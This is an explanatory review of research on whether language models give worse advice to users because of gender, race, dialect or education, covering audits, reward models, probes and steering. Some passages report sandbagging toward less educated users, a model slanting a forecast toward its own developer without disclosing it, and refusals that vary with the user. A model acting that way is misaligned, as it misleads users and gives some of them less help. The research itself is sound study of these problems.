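# Do language models give worse advice to some users because of who they are?

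## What worse advice means and how a model learns about its user

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, advise millions of people on pay, health, money and family. The advice can depend on who is asking. Researchers check for this by sending a model the same request twice and changing only what the request reveals about the user, a method known as a counterfactual audit. In one version, from *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a user with an upcoming job interview in Denver asks what salary to open with. The job and city stay the same while the description of the user changes.

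*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports large tests of this kind. In the first study, the researchers sent 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice on behalf of a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, in one of three professional jobs. The recommended salary was $2,408 higher on average when the user was a man. In the second, they sent 80,000 requests to four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models again recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

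Nothing in the requests suggested that the women were less qualified or would accept less. A cue alone, meaning anything that signals a trait of the user, changed the figure. Some traits rarely appear in the text that models learn from, are portrayed negatively there, or lead raters to rate an answer lower. If people with these devalued traits get worse advice, they will have trouble noticing, because each user sees only one answer.

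Many people could be affected. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about half use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. Anthropic sampled conversations with its model Claude for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance, mostly on health, careers, relationships and money. Some of those users wrote that they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, and these users are also the least likely to get a second opinion.

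### How a chatbot comes to give advice

A language model continues a passage of text by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), picking a token, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Because the pick is partly random, the same question can produce different answers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict the next token across a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers each time it predicts badly. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict, including stereotypes about women or nurses that no developer wrote in as rules. One early system completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

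A model fresh from pretraining makes a poor adviser, since it will continue a question in any way that looks likely. Developers therefore go on to train it on human preferences. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual procedure. Paid raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, following the developer's guidelines. Their choices train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the standard formula puts the probability that a person prefers answer 1 at

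1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

so that a lead of one point corresponds to about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices. The chatbot then goes through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that pushes it towards answers with high scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the choices, but the choices still come from particular people with particular tastes. Preference training also teaches the chatbot to refuse some requests, such as those the developer considers dangerous.

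The company that runs a chatbot inserts a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user normally does not see, before the user's first message. The model receives the system prompt and the conversation so far as one long text, which is its only information about the user. A chatbot with stored memory can appear to remember someone from last month because its software saved a note and added it to that text.

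### How a user's traits reach the model

A trait can therefore affect the advice only if something in the text reveals it. Users reveal a trait most directly by stating it. They do so for good reasons, since age matters to a question about pensions and pregnancy matters to one about medicines.

Users can reveal their names incidentally. Someone who wants help with a résumé, for example, will usually paste it in with their name included. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and that the name was the most common single note in its stored memory. ChatGPT also lets users write a profile of themselves, which can mention religion, disability or anything else. The model then receives this profile even with unrelated questions.

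Users can delete a stored memory or leave out their gender, but they have much less control over how they write. Dialect and the mistakes people make when writing English as a second language are cues to who a user is, and they can appear in any message.

Models can also infer who a user is from earlier conversation. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave models artificial conversations full of stereotypical hints and found that the models inferred the user's demographic group from them. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user explicitly claimed a different identity, so telling the model who you are does not reliably correct a wrong guess. Guesses will often be wrong because a cue like a first name is weak evidence of race or gender, and some people will get advice shaped by a trait they do not have.

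### Three senses of "devalued"

A trait may be rare in the training text. The best-documented case is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic classifier on 12 collections of pretraining text. The classifier labelled an even smaller share of documents as AAE in one collection restricted to educational material than in the other 11, where the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%. These figures may be too high, because native speakers who checked a sample from one collection, C4, found no recognisable features of the dialect in more than half of the texts. Many of those texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

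Text can also portray a group badly, no matter how often the group appears in it. Deas and colleagues estimated that more than a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to reproduce and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. The estimate is uncertain because the three annotators hardly agreed about which texts were stereotyped or inappropriate.

Finally, raters or reward models may give lower scores to text that shows a particular trait, such as a dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known, first in mainstream English and then in a rule-based translation into African American English (AAE). Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on average in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. Most of the models also gave the translated answers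 lower scores than the originals. On human-written texts, though, the results were mixed, and nine models significantly preferred the AAE version. The lower scores for translated answers may therefore be partly due to clumsy machine translation rather than the dialect.

Reward models can also give low scores to words that name a group. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models rank several thousand things, people and concepts as answers to the question of what is the greatest ever, and compared the rankings with the votes of internet volunteers. The volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful output, which teaches a reward model to mark down words that often appear in abuse. The finding is about words in an answer and does not show that Black users get worse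 advice.

Low scores do not always affect what the chatbot learns. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which a reward model scored identical answers while only the race or gender in the prompt changed. Answers scored higher when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a Black person, by 0.331 points if the chatbot had written them for the white version of the prompt and by 0.153 if it had written them for the Black version. The training method compares only answers to the same prompt, so a flat bonus for white prompts would have no effect. The gap between the two numbers does have an effect, because it rewards the chatbot for fitting its answer to the race in the prompt.

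AAE is arguably devalued in all three senses, but many traits are devalued in only one. Women appear throughout the training text, and the problem is what the text associates them with. For a person with a very rare disease, the problem is that hardly anyone has written about the condition, even though none of what exists is unkind.

### Different, biased and worse

Two users can get different answers without either answer being worse. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) notes that when users asked ChatGPT for a story, those with female-sounding names more often got a female protagonist, which some people would like and others would not.

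An answer is biased when it differs in a way that follows a stereotype about the user's group, but it may still be no worse than the alternative. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user who typed only "44:4" into a version of GPT-4o-mini that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. When the user was called Melissa, the reply was about a ratio of adults to infants, and when the user was called Anthony, it was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. A single pair of replies could differ by chance. If the pattern held up, it would be a stereotype, even though the two replies were equally useless. The finished model gave both users the same answer, 11.

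Worse advice serves the user less well by a standard that applies to everyone: whether the facts are right, whether it is safe to act on, or whether it leaves the person with less money or fewer options than they could have had. There is a quality gap when one group's answers are worse on average. The salary tests are slightly harder to judge because a lower opening figure is not necessarily bad advice, since people can also ask for too much. But the candidates differed only in gender, so one of the two figures must be the poorer advice, unless employers would react differently to a man and a woman who asked for the same sum.

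The same answer can be good for one user and dangerous for another. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, imagine someone asking how to get in shape for a big event. A moderate calorie deficit is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be disastrous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The researchers put health and finance questions, with no details about the user, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model grade the answers for safety from 1 to 7. The answers averaged about 5 when the grader had no information about the user and about 3 when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable one. Adding realistic personal details to the questions did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not formally validate the grader against human experts, so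 the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Still, a chatbot that ignored every cue about its users would treat them all alike and fail some of them badly.

Advice can be worse because it misses a danger or because it is too cautious, as when one user gets a usable answer and another gets a suggestion to consult a professional. Outright refusal is the extreme form of excess caution. A developer who makes a model more careful with people who seem vulnerable, to avoid missing dangers, will also make it more timid with people who merely resemble them. Advice can also be factually wrong, which is the easiest problem to check, at least where an answer key exists. A model can also be condescending, for example by using simpler words and thinner explanations with a user who needs neither.

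Lower ambition may be the hardest form of worse advice to see. Born and colleagues had the models rank 25 things a candidate could negotiate for. The models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although no request mentioned children or a wish for flexible hours. Each list looks sensible alone, and plenty of women and men would want what is on the women's list, so the steering is visible only when the lists are compared. Born and colleagues measured advice and did not follow anyone's career, so their results don't show whether the steering costs anyone money.

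### Users and applicants

Most older research on biased algorithms studies how systems treat people who don't use them, such as job applicants, borrowers, and defendants awaiting sentence. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to these people third-person fairness, and fairness to a chatbot's user first-person fairness. They argue that chatbots call for more attention to first-person fairness, since people may use them more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

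The counterfactual audit comes from the older tradition. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending employers thousands of fictitious job applications. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Callbacks and loan approvals are easy to count, so a researcher can compare the rates for two groups. Advice is open-ended text whose quality has to be judged, and the result depends on the judge. Eloundou and colleagues relied on a language model for most of that judging and found no significant difference in quality between users with different names.

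Findings about how models treat applicants also can't replace findings about how they treat users. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Alex Tamkin and others in which a model making yes-or-no decisions about people gave women roughly 34% better odds than men. Three years later, Born and colleagues tested different models on a different task, and those models advised women to ask for less.

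## How training can count against some groups

Contradictory results like these are less surprising given how many steps go into making a chatbot. Developers decide which text to keep, the model learns associations from that text, and training on raters' choices then changes its answers. Each step could make advice worse for some group, and a later step can hide or reverse the effect of an earlier one.

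### Filters and African American English

Raw web text is full of spam, pornography and machine-made junk, so developers filter it before pretraining. The crudest filters remove any page that contains a word on a banned list. Others score each page for language, toxicity or quality, and developers discard pages that score badly. If a filter mistakes African American English (AAE) for bad or offensive English, the model will have less of it to learn from and may later misread people who write that way.

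Deas and colleagues could measure the effect of one word list directly, because C4 exists in versions with and without it. Their counts imply that the list removed about 37% of the documents their classifier had labelled as AAE, but less than 8% of all documents. In the AAE that remained, the missing "is" in sentences such as "he running" was much rarer, though it had been the most common feature of the dialect before filtering. The list also partly achieved its purpose, since annotators found fewer inappropriate or stereotyped texts in the filtered version.

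The researchers then ran 16 newer filters on equal numbers of AAE and mainstream texts from a large web collection. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAE texts. However, the AAE sample consisted of texts that the classifier had rated at least 80% likely to be AAE. When native speakers checked C4 texts in that range, they recognised the dialect in fewer than a third. If the web collection resembles C4, some of the texts removed from the AAE sample were junk rather than dialect.

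Deas and colleagues also compared how the filters treated interviews with AAE speakers, rap lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the interviews than the other two kinds of text. But transcripts of everyday spoken AAE are scarce online, and the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Little AAE is left in the collections, between one document in 14,000 and one in 550 in the general ones and about one in 110,000 in the educational one.

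The few documents in African American English (AAE) are also a poor sample of how people talk. About 12% of the AAE documents in the filtered version of C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Annotators judged that 51% of the texts in which they recognised features of AAE were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and some were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things.

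### From the text to the answers

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of such data in what models write. They told three models to play an African American person giving a long interview, and compared the results with real interviews. The models often misused the grammar of African American English. Llama 3, for example, used the habitual "be" (as in "he be driving") only 14% as often as people did. They also read ten interviews from each model and found many stories of absent fathers, violent neighbourhoods and escape through basketball, alongside some pride in Black history and community work.

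These stories suggest that the models learned stereotypes, but Dunlap and McCoy did not trace them to particular training text. The instructions also named the speaker's race, so that label, rather than the dialect, may have prompted the stereotypes. A model that writes a stereotyped character may still give a real user sound advice.

According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), Hofmann and others had earlier found that models trained with human feedback described African Americans positively when the text named their race, but negatively when only the dialect implied it. Preference training may have suppressed the open stereotypes and left the associations with dialect in place.

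In their own experiment, Haq and Saldías had two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, complete sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. When the request was in AAE, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the original text than when it was in standard English. Refusals went up when the user wrote in standard English and said he was Black. These results don't fit a simple account in which scarce data leads to worse answers. But only the one-line instruction was in dialect, and the researchers had written it themselves with a model's help, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the models would understand someone who described a medical problem or a family quarrel in AAE.

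A model's associations can also be strong without affecting its decisions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4o closely associates men with male-dominated jobs, yet does not systematically favour men when it selects candidates for those jobs. So a stereotype in the training text, or even in a word-association test, is weak evidence that a model gives some users worse advice.

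### Preference training and the majority's taste

To fit a reward model to the raters' choices, developers minimise a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the pairs of answers. For one pair, the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is an answer's score and σ is the standard formula that turns a lead in score into a probability. The loss is thus the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.69 if the two answers score the same, 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one point.

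Averaging raters' preferences can work against a small group. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a brief answer to a question, and the other 10%, who share a background, prefer a detailed one. The reward model's average loss is smallest when it scores the brief answer higher by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. Reinforcement learning will then push the chatbot towards brief answers for everybody. The reward model could in principle learn to score answers differently when a prompt reveals that the user belongs to the smaller group, but it would need enough examples of such prompts.

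Preference datasets contain little African American English (AAE). In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the errors they found. Their 1,843 prompts came from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. To translate the prompts and answers into AAE, they applied ten grammar rules and then rules that respell words to match their pronunciation. AAE speakers had checked both sets of rules in earlier work. These speakers rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

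Translation into AAE lowered the accuracy of every reward model by 1 to 7 percentage points, from starting levels of 70% to 89%. Some of the mistakes made the preferred answer less careful, and others made it less helpful. When a user asked for help interpreting a blood test, one reward model scored a cautious answer higher in mainstream English, but in AAE it scored an eager offer to review the results higher. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another model scored sympathetic advice higher in mainstream English, but in AAE it scored a flat refusal higher.

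Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same answer in the two dialects. Even when the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. The preference was nearly as strong as when the prompt was in mainstream English. Training with these reward models would therefore push a chatbot to answer in mainstream English whatever the user's dialect. Many users may not mind. In a study Mire and colleagues cite, AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

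The loss of accuracy is more worrying, because it could teach a chatbot to give worse answers in either dialect. But the researchers translated the answers as well as the prompts. If a chatbot almost always writes in mainstream English, its reward model will rarely have to choose between two answers in AAE. A test closer to real training would translate only the prompt, and accuracy may well drop less in that case.

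### Raters who share the user's mistakes

Raters can also be wrong about the facts. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) suggest that raters who know little about a topic are likely to favour an answer that confirms what they already believe, even when it is false. They say a chatbot trained on those choices may then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

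The researchers credit this hypothesis to Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 tested whether models endorse misconceptions when the user appears uneducated, a behaviour they called sandbagging. Perez and colleagues described the user as either "very educated" or "very uneducated" and used questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the 2022 study covered no publicly available models and reported no baseline accuracy. Without a baseline, a gap could mean that the uneducated user got worse answers than usual or that the educated user got better ones. The study is now mainly of historical interest, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found lower accuracy for less educated users in three models from 2024.

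The hypothesis doesn't fully explain why less educated users would get worse answers than other users. If raters reward misconceptions, answers should get worse for everybody. For the harm to fall on less educated users in particular, raters would have to reward misconceptions more often when the prompt suggests that its writer has little education. This could happen if raters write their own prompts, because a rater with little education might both reveal it in the prompt and reward a false answer.

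The cause may instead lie in pretraining. If questions in clumsy English tend to appear online with poor answers, a model trained to predict text would learn to answer such questions poorly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues name bias in the training data as a possible cause, but also suggest that preference training may discourage models from answering people they might mislead. They tested only finished models, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Testing the same model before and after preference training would help.

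### Implicit valuations of people

Another hypothesis is that training leaves a model with a general ranking of people, which could affect how well it advises them. The best-known evidence for such rankings is in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers repeatedly gave models two outcomes, such as different numbers of people saved in different countries, and made them pick one. Larger models chose more consistently. If a model picked A over B and B over C, it would usually pick A over C as well. A "preference" in this research is a pattern in such choices, and need not involve any feeling.

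To turn choices into numbers, the researchers gave each outcome a utility, a measure of how strongly the model favours it. The utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each country they fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives there. Setting two countries' curves equal gives an exchange rate between lives. If both have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, for example, then ten lives in one country count as much as one in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

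GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. It also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about a later experiment with other models, reports that they valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and Muslims and atheists far above Christians. If these rankings shaped advice, Americans and Western Europeans would be among those who got worse advice. An explanation based on scarce training data would predict the reverse, since English-language text about those groups is plentiful.

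Critics doubt that these exchange rates are stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put similar choices to five models while they were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one, so the exact figure would be meaningless, though the two lives would still be weighted unequally.

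*Mind the Gap* (2026) raises a more basic objection to forced-choice questions, citing evidence that the answers depend heavily on framing and generalise poorly to other settings. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) cites a study that gave models trade-offs written for AI subjects and found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of model-category combinations. Those trade-offs differed from choices between human lives, so the result does not directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, but it suggests that consistency on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

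### Do the rankings affect what models do?

For users, the stability of a ranking matters less than whether it changes the help they get. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, using five leading models and 72 possible donation recipients. They measured which recipients each model preferred, then asked it in separate conversations where a user should donate. The rankings from the models' preferences and from their advice were almost identical, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low.

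Asking a model where to donate is much like asking it which recipient is better, so a strong correlation is not surprising. When the researchers had the models answer reading questions to win money for a recipient, the ranking made little difference to accuracy. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred recipient stood to gain, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. The researchers found no significant effect on more complex tasks, but that test was too small to detect a weak one.

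Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran the experiment that *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prize for the best entry was an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality or religion. Language-model judges who did not know the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, since work won 76.8% of comparisons when the instructions stressed the importance of doing well.

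Other results give more reason for concern about advice. In one test in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI boom was to collapse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose that the company had influenced its answer. In another test, a user thinking of leaving for a less interesting job asked for research on how much interesting work matters, and Claude's answers again depended on which company had made the offer. Many of the biases were small, and GPT models showed none on the AI boom question.

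These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. A prize for a third party gives a model no obvious reason to write a worse essay, whereas a forecast or a recommendation can favour one option over another. A model's preferences may therefore affect its advice more than its ordinary writing. But the experiments varied the company, the recipient of a donation or the people who would benefit, and never the person asking. A direct test would measure how a model ranks people of different nationalities, have users of those nationalities ask for the same advice, and check whether the quality of the advice followed the ranking. Until someone finds such a link, it is speculation that models give worse advice to people they "value" less.

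### Linking training to advice

The other explanations also lack a direct test. Researchers could test whether filtering harms AAE speakers by training two models that differ only in whether a filter has removed AAE text, then comparing the advice each gives to the same users. They could test preference training in the same way, using two groups of raters who differ in expertise. Few studies seem to have changed the training data and then measured advice. Pretraining a large model is expensive, and outsiders cannot examine the data behind commercial models such as GPT-4o. Deas and colleagues analysed collections of text without training a model on them, and Mire and colleagues tested reward models without using them to train a chatbot. Most claims that a particular stage of training causes a quality gap are therefore inferences from separate pieces of evidence.

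## Whether the model's guess about the user changes its answer

The usual explanation for how training bias affects advice is that the model guesses who the user is, and that guess changes what it recommends. These two steps need separate evidence. A model could guess that a user is a woman without changing its advice. It could also give women different advice without guessing their gender, for example by responding to a topic that women bring up more often than men.

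### Reading the guess from inside the model

As a language model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in each of its layers. If the model has worked out that a user is elderly, the activations should differ from those for a young user. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a difference. Researchers take conversations with users whose age they know, run them through the model, save the activations from one layer and train the classifier to predict age from them. They then test it on conversations it has not seen. The usual probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

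p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are activations, the w's are weights, and σ is the formula that reward models use to turn a lead in score into a probability. Training adjusts only the weights and leaves the language model as it was.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model now long out of date. They had no real conversations labelled with users' traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 artificial ones, playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After the user's last message they added "I think the age of this user is", or the same with another trait, and trained the probes on the activations at the end of that phrase. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that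 Llama 2 had an internal model of its user, and built a dashboard that displayed it during a chat.

A probe can also score well simply because the text gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked for this with a classifier that used no language model at all. It relied on weighted counts of the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations, and it did about as well as the probes:

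| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Probe on Llama 2's activations | Counts from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% |

All four probe scores lie within the margin of error of the text-only scores. This is unsurprising, since the models that wrote the conversations were instructed to make each one reflect the user's trait. But when Garg trained the text-only classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so part of the original score came from the writing habits of the model that invented the users, not from clues about the trait.

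The reanalysis shows that a probe's accuracy does not establish that the model has inferred who the user is. It does not show that Llama 2 made no such inference. The probe would also have scored around 98% if the model had made one, and a classifier using only word counts is already so accurate that a probe has almost no room to do better. Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes were not just picking up clues in the raw text, because their accuracy rose from layer to layer. This is weak evidence, as later layers may only rearrange the same clues into a form that a simple classifier can use. The problem does not apply to all probes. A published probe for whether a statement is true reached 97% on a kind of statement it had not been trained on, while Garg's text-only classifier did no better than chance.

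### Stereotypes and real conversations

The artificial conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues used in 2025 are a better test, because they separate what users say about themselves from what a stereotype might suggest. The researchers trained probes only on opening greetings, some of which stated a trait. They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user stated no trait but asked for advice about six stereotyped items, such as miso soup, beer or trips to the mall. A classifier that only counted words in the greetings could not have learned to connect miso soup with Asian users, so the connection had to come from the language model.

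In Gemma 2 9B, the probe classed up to 98.8% of users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The model's own replies may explain some of this, since a reply that recommends other Asian dishes contains the word "Asian", which the probe had learned from the greetings. When users stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe on Llama picked the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model that had to fill in a user's gender put "Male" for someone who liked lifting heavy weights.

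Users' traits are harder to guess from real conversations. PRISM, a public dataset, holds 8,011 conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to guess seven traits from each conversation. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency, and it never guessed that a user was 55 or older. Probes on two smaller models did only modestly better than chance. Even when choosing between two equally common groups, the best probe scored about 70 out of 100. The researchers had switched off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning, so it may be able to infer more with reasoning on.

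A long chat history reveals much more about a user. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their traits and asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises a model both for wrongly placing people in a group and for missing its members. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, whereas always naming the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The country score may be inflated, because the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity and could have left place names in.

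The mistakes followed stereotypes. Llama correctly guessed the gender of 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it often got women wrong because they had asked about software or finance. It guessed that many Nigerians and Pakistanis with fluent English or technical skills were American or British, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation may therefore make fairly confident guesses about its user that are wrong in predictable ways. But Zaman and Garimella asked the model to guess, as did the researchers who tested Kimi. A model that can guess a user's gender on request may not do so while answering a question about rent.

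### Changing the guess on purpose

To find out whether a guess affects the answer, researchers can alter it and watch what happens. In activation steering, they add a chosen direction v to the model's activations x while it writes:

x′ = x + Nv,

where N sets the strength of the push. Chen and colleagues took their directions from the weights of a second set of probes, which they had trained on the user's last message. They steered Llama 2 towards opposite kinds of user, such as one with a college education and one with little schooling, and collected both answers to the same question. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to its user. Over 30 questions per trait, it succeeded 93% of the time for gender, 97% for socioeconomic status and 100% for age and education. Guesswork would have given 50%.

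In one case, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it told the user that there were no direct flights. That advice is clearly worse, since it hides an option the user might have wanted. Most of the test was less clear-cut, because the researchers had picked questions whose answers might well vary with the trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They also steered the model strongly, with N set to 8 in ten layers at once. The experiment shows that steering along these directions can change Llama 2's answers, but an ordinary conversation with a poorer user may never move the activations that far.

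The 2025 experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues also included answers without steering. When users asked outright what their race or gender was, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers, so asking a chatbot what it assumes about you is a poor check. The assumptions appeared in answers to other requests. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Steering the models towards the user's stated identity mostly overcame the stereotypes, but they mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when steered towards having no information about the user.

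In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined both steps in the same three small open models. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences a novice might write, and treated the difference as a direction for expertise. Steering the models towards expertise made their answers to work questions harder to read, and steering them away from it made the answers simpler. In a hiring test, Gemma 2 2B accepted about 50% of candidates without steering, 75% when steered towards expertise and 25% when steered away from it.

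The researchers then stopped steering the models and had users state their race, gender or income. These statements shifted the models' internal expertise scores, though not always as a stereotype would predict. Gemma 2 9B, for example, gave high expertise scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender. In the hiring test, where candidates' names signalled race and gender, acceptance rates did not differ significantly between groups. So a model can hold a skewed estimate of a user's expertise, and steering that estimate far enough can change its answers, even though its ordinary answers barely differ between groups. Reading level is a crude measure of advice and would miss a factual error or a lower salary recommendation.

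### The same questions after different conversations

The largest tests of ordinary answers use real conversations as the cue to who the user is. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed every PRISM conversation before a set of questions on medicine, law, government benefits, politics and pay. For example, a user who has had a fever for a few weeks might ask whether to go to the emergency room, or a user with a job offer might ask what starting salary to request. The questions were worded the same for everyone, and the correct answers did not depend on who was asking.

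The researchers asked Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B these questions. For yes-or-no questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to "Yes" and called a question sensitive if that probability differed significantly between two groups at the 5% level. In some of the five areas, more than half of the questions were sensitive to whether the user was Black or white, or a woman or a man, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance.

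No group did worse on every topic. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white ones, but Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits. Both were also more likely to tell users from most non-white groups to see a doctor, and less likely to tell older people to see one. On legal questions, the two models tended to be biased in opposite directions.

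Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated this test in 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, and added 26,521 conversations from a second dataset. They too found many significant differences between groups. Where salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $360 and was at most $571. In the other areas, the two groups furthest apart differed on fewer than 1.5 questions in 50 on average, and on 2.5 at most.

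"More than half the questions" and "at most 2.5 in 50" sound irreconcilable, yet the salary figures from the two studies nearly agree. Much of the dispute is about what to count. A statistically significant gap is one that chance is unlikely to have produced, and with enough data even a tiny gap qualifies. Suppose salary recommendations vary between conversations with a standard deviation of $1,300, and a researcher compares two groups with 2,000 independent conversations each. The standard error of the gap is

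$1,300 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ $41,

so any gap above about $80 would count as significant. On a salary of $80,000, that is a tenth of one per cent.

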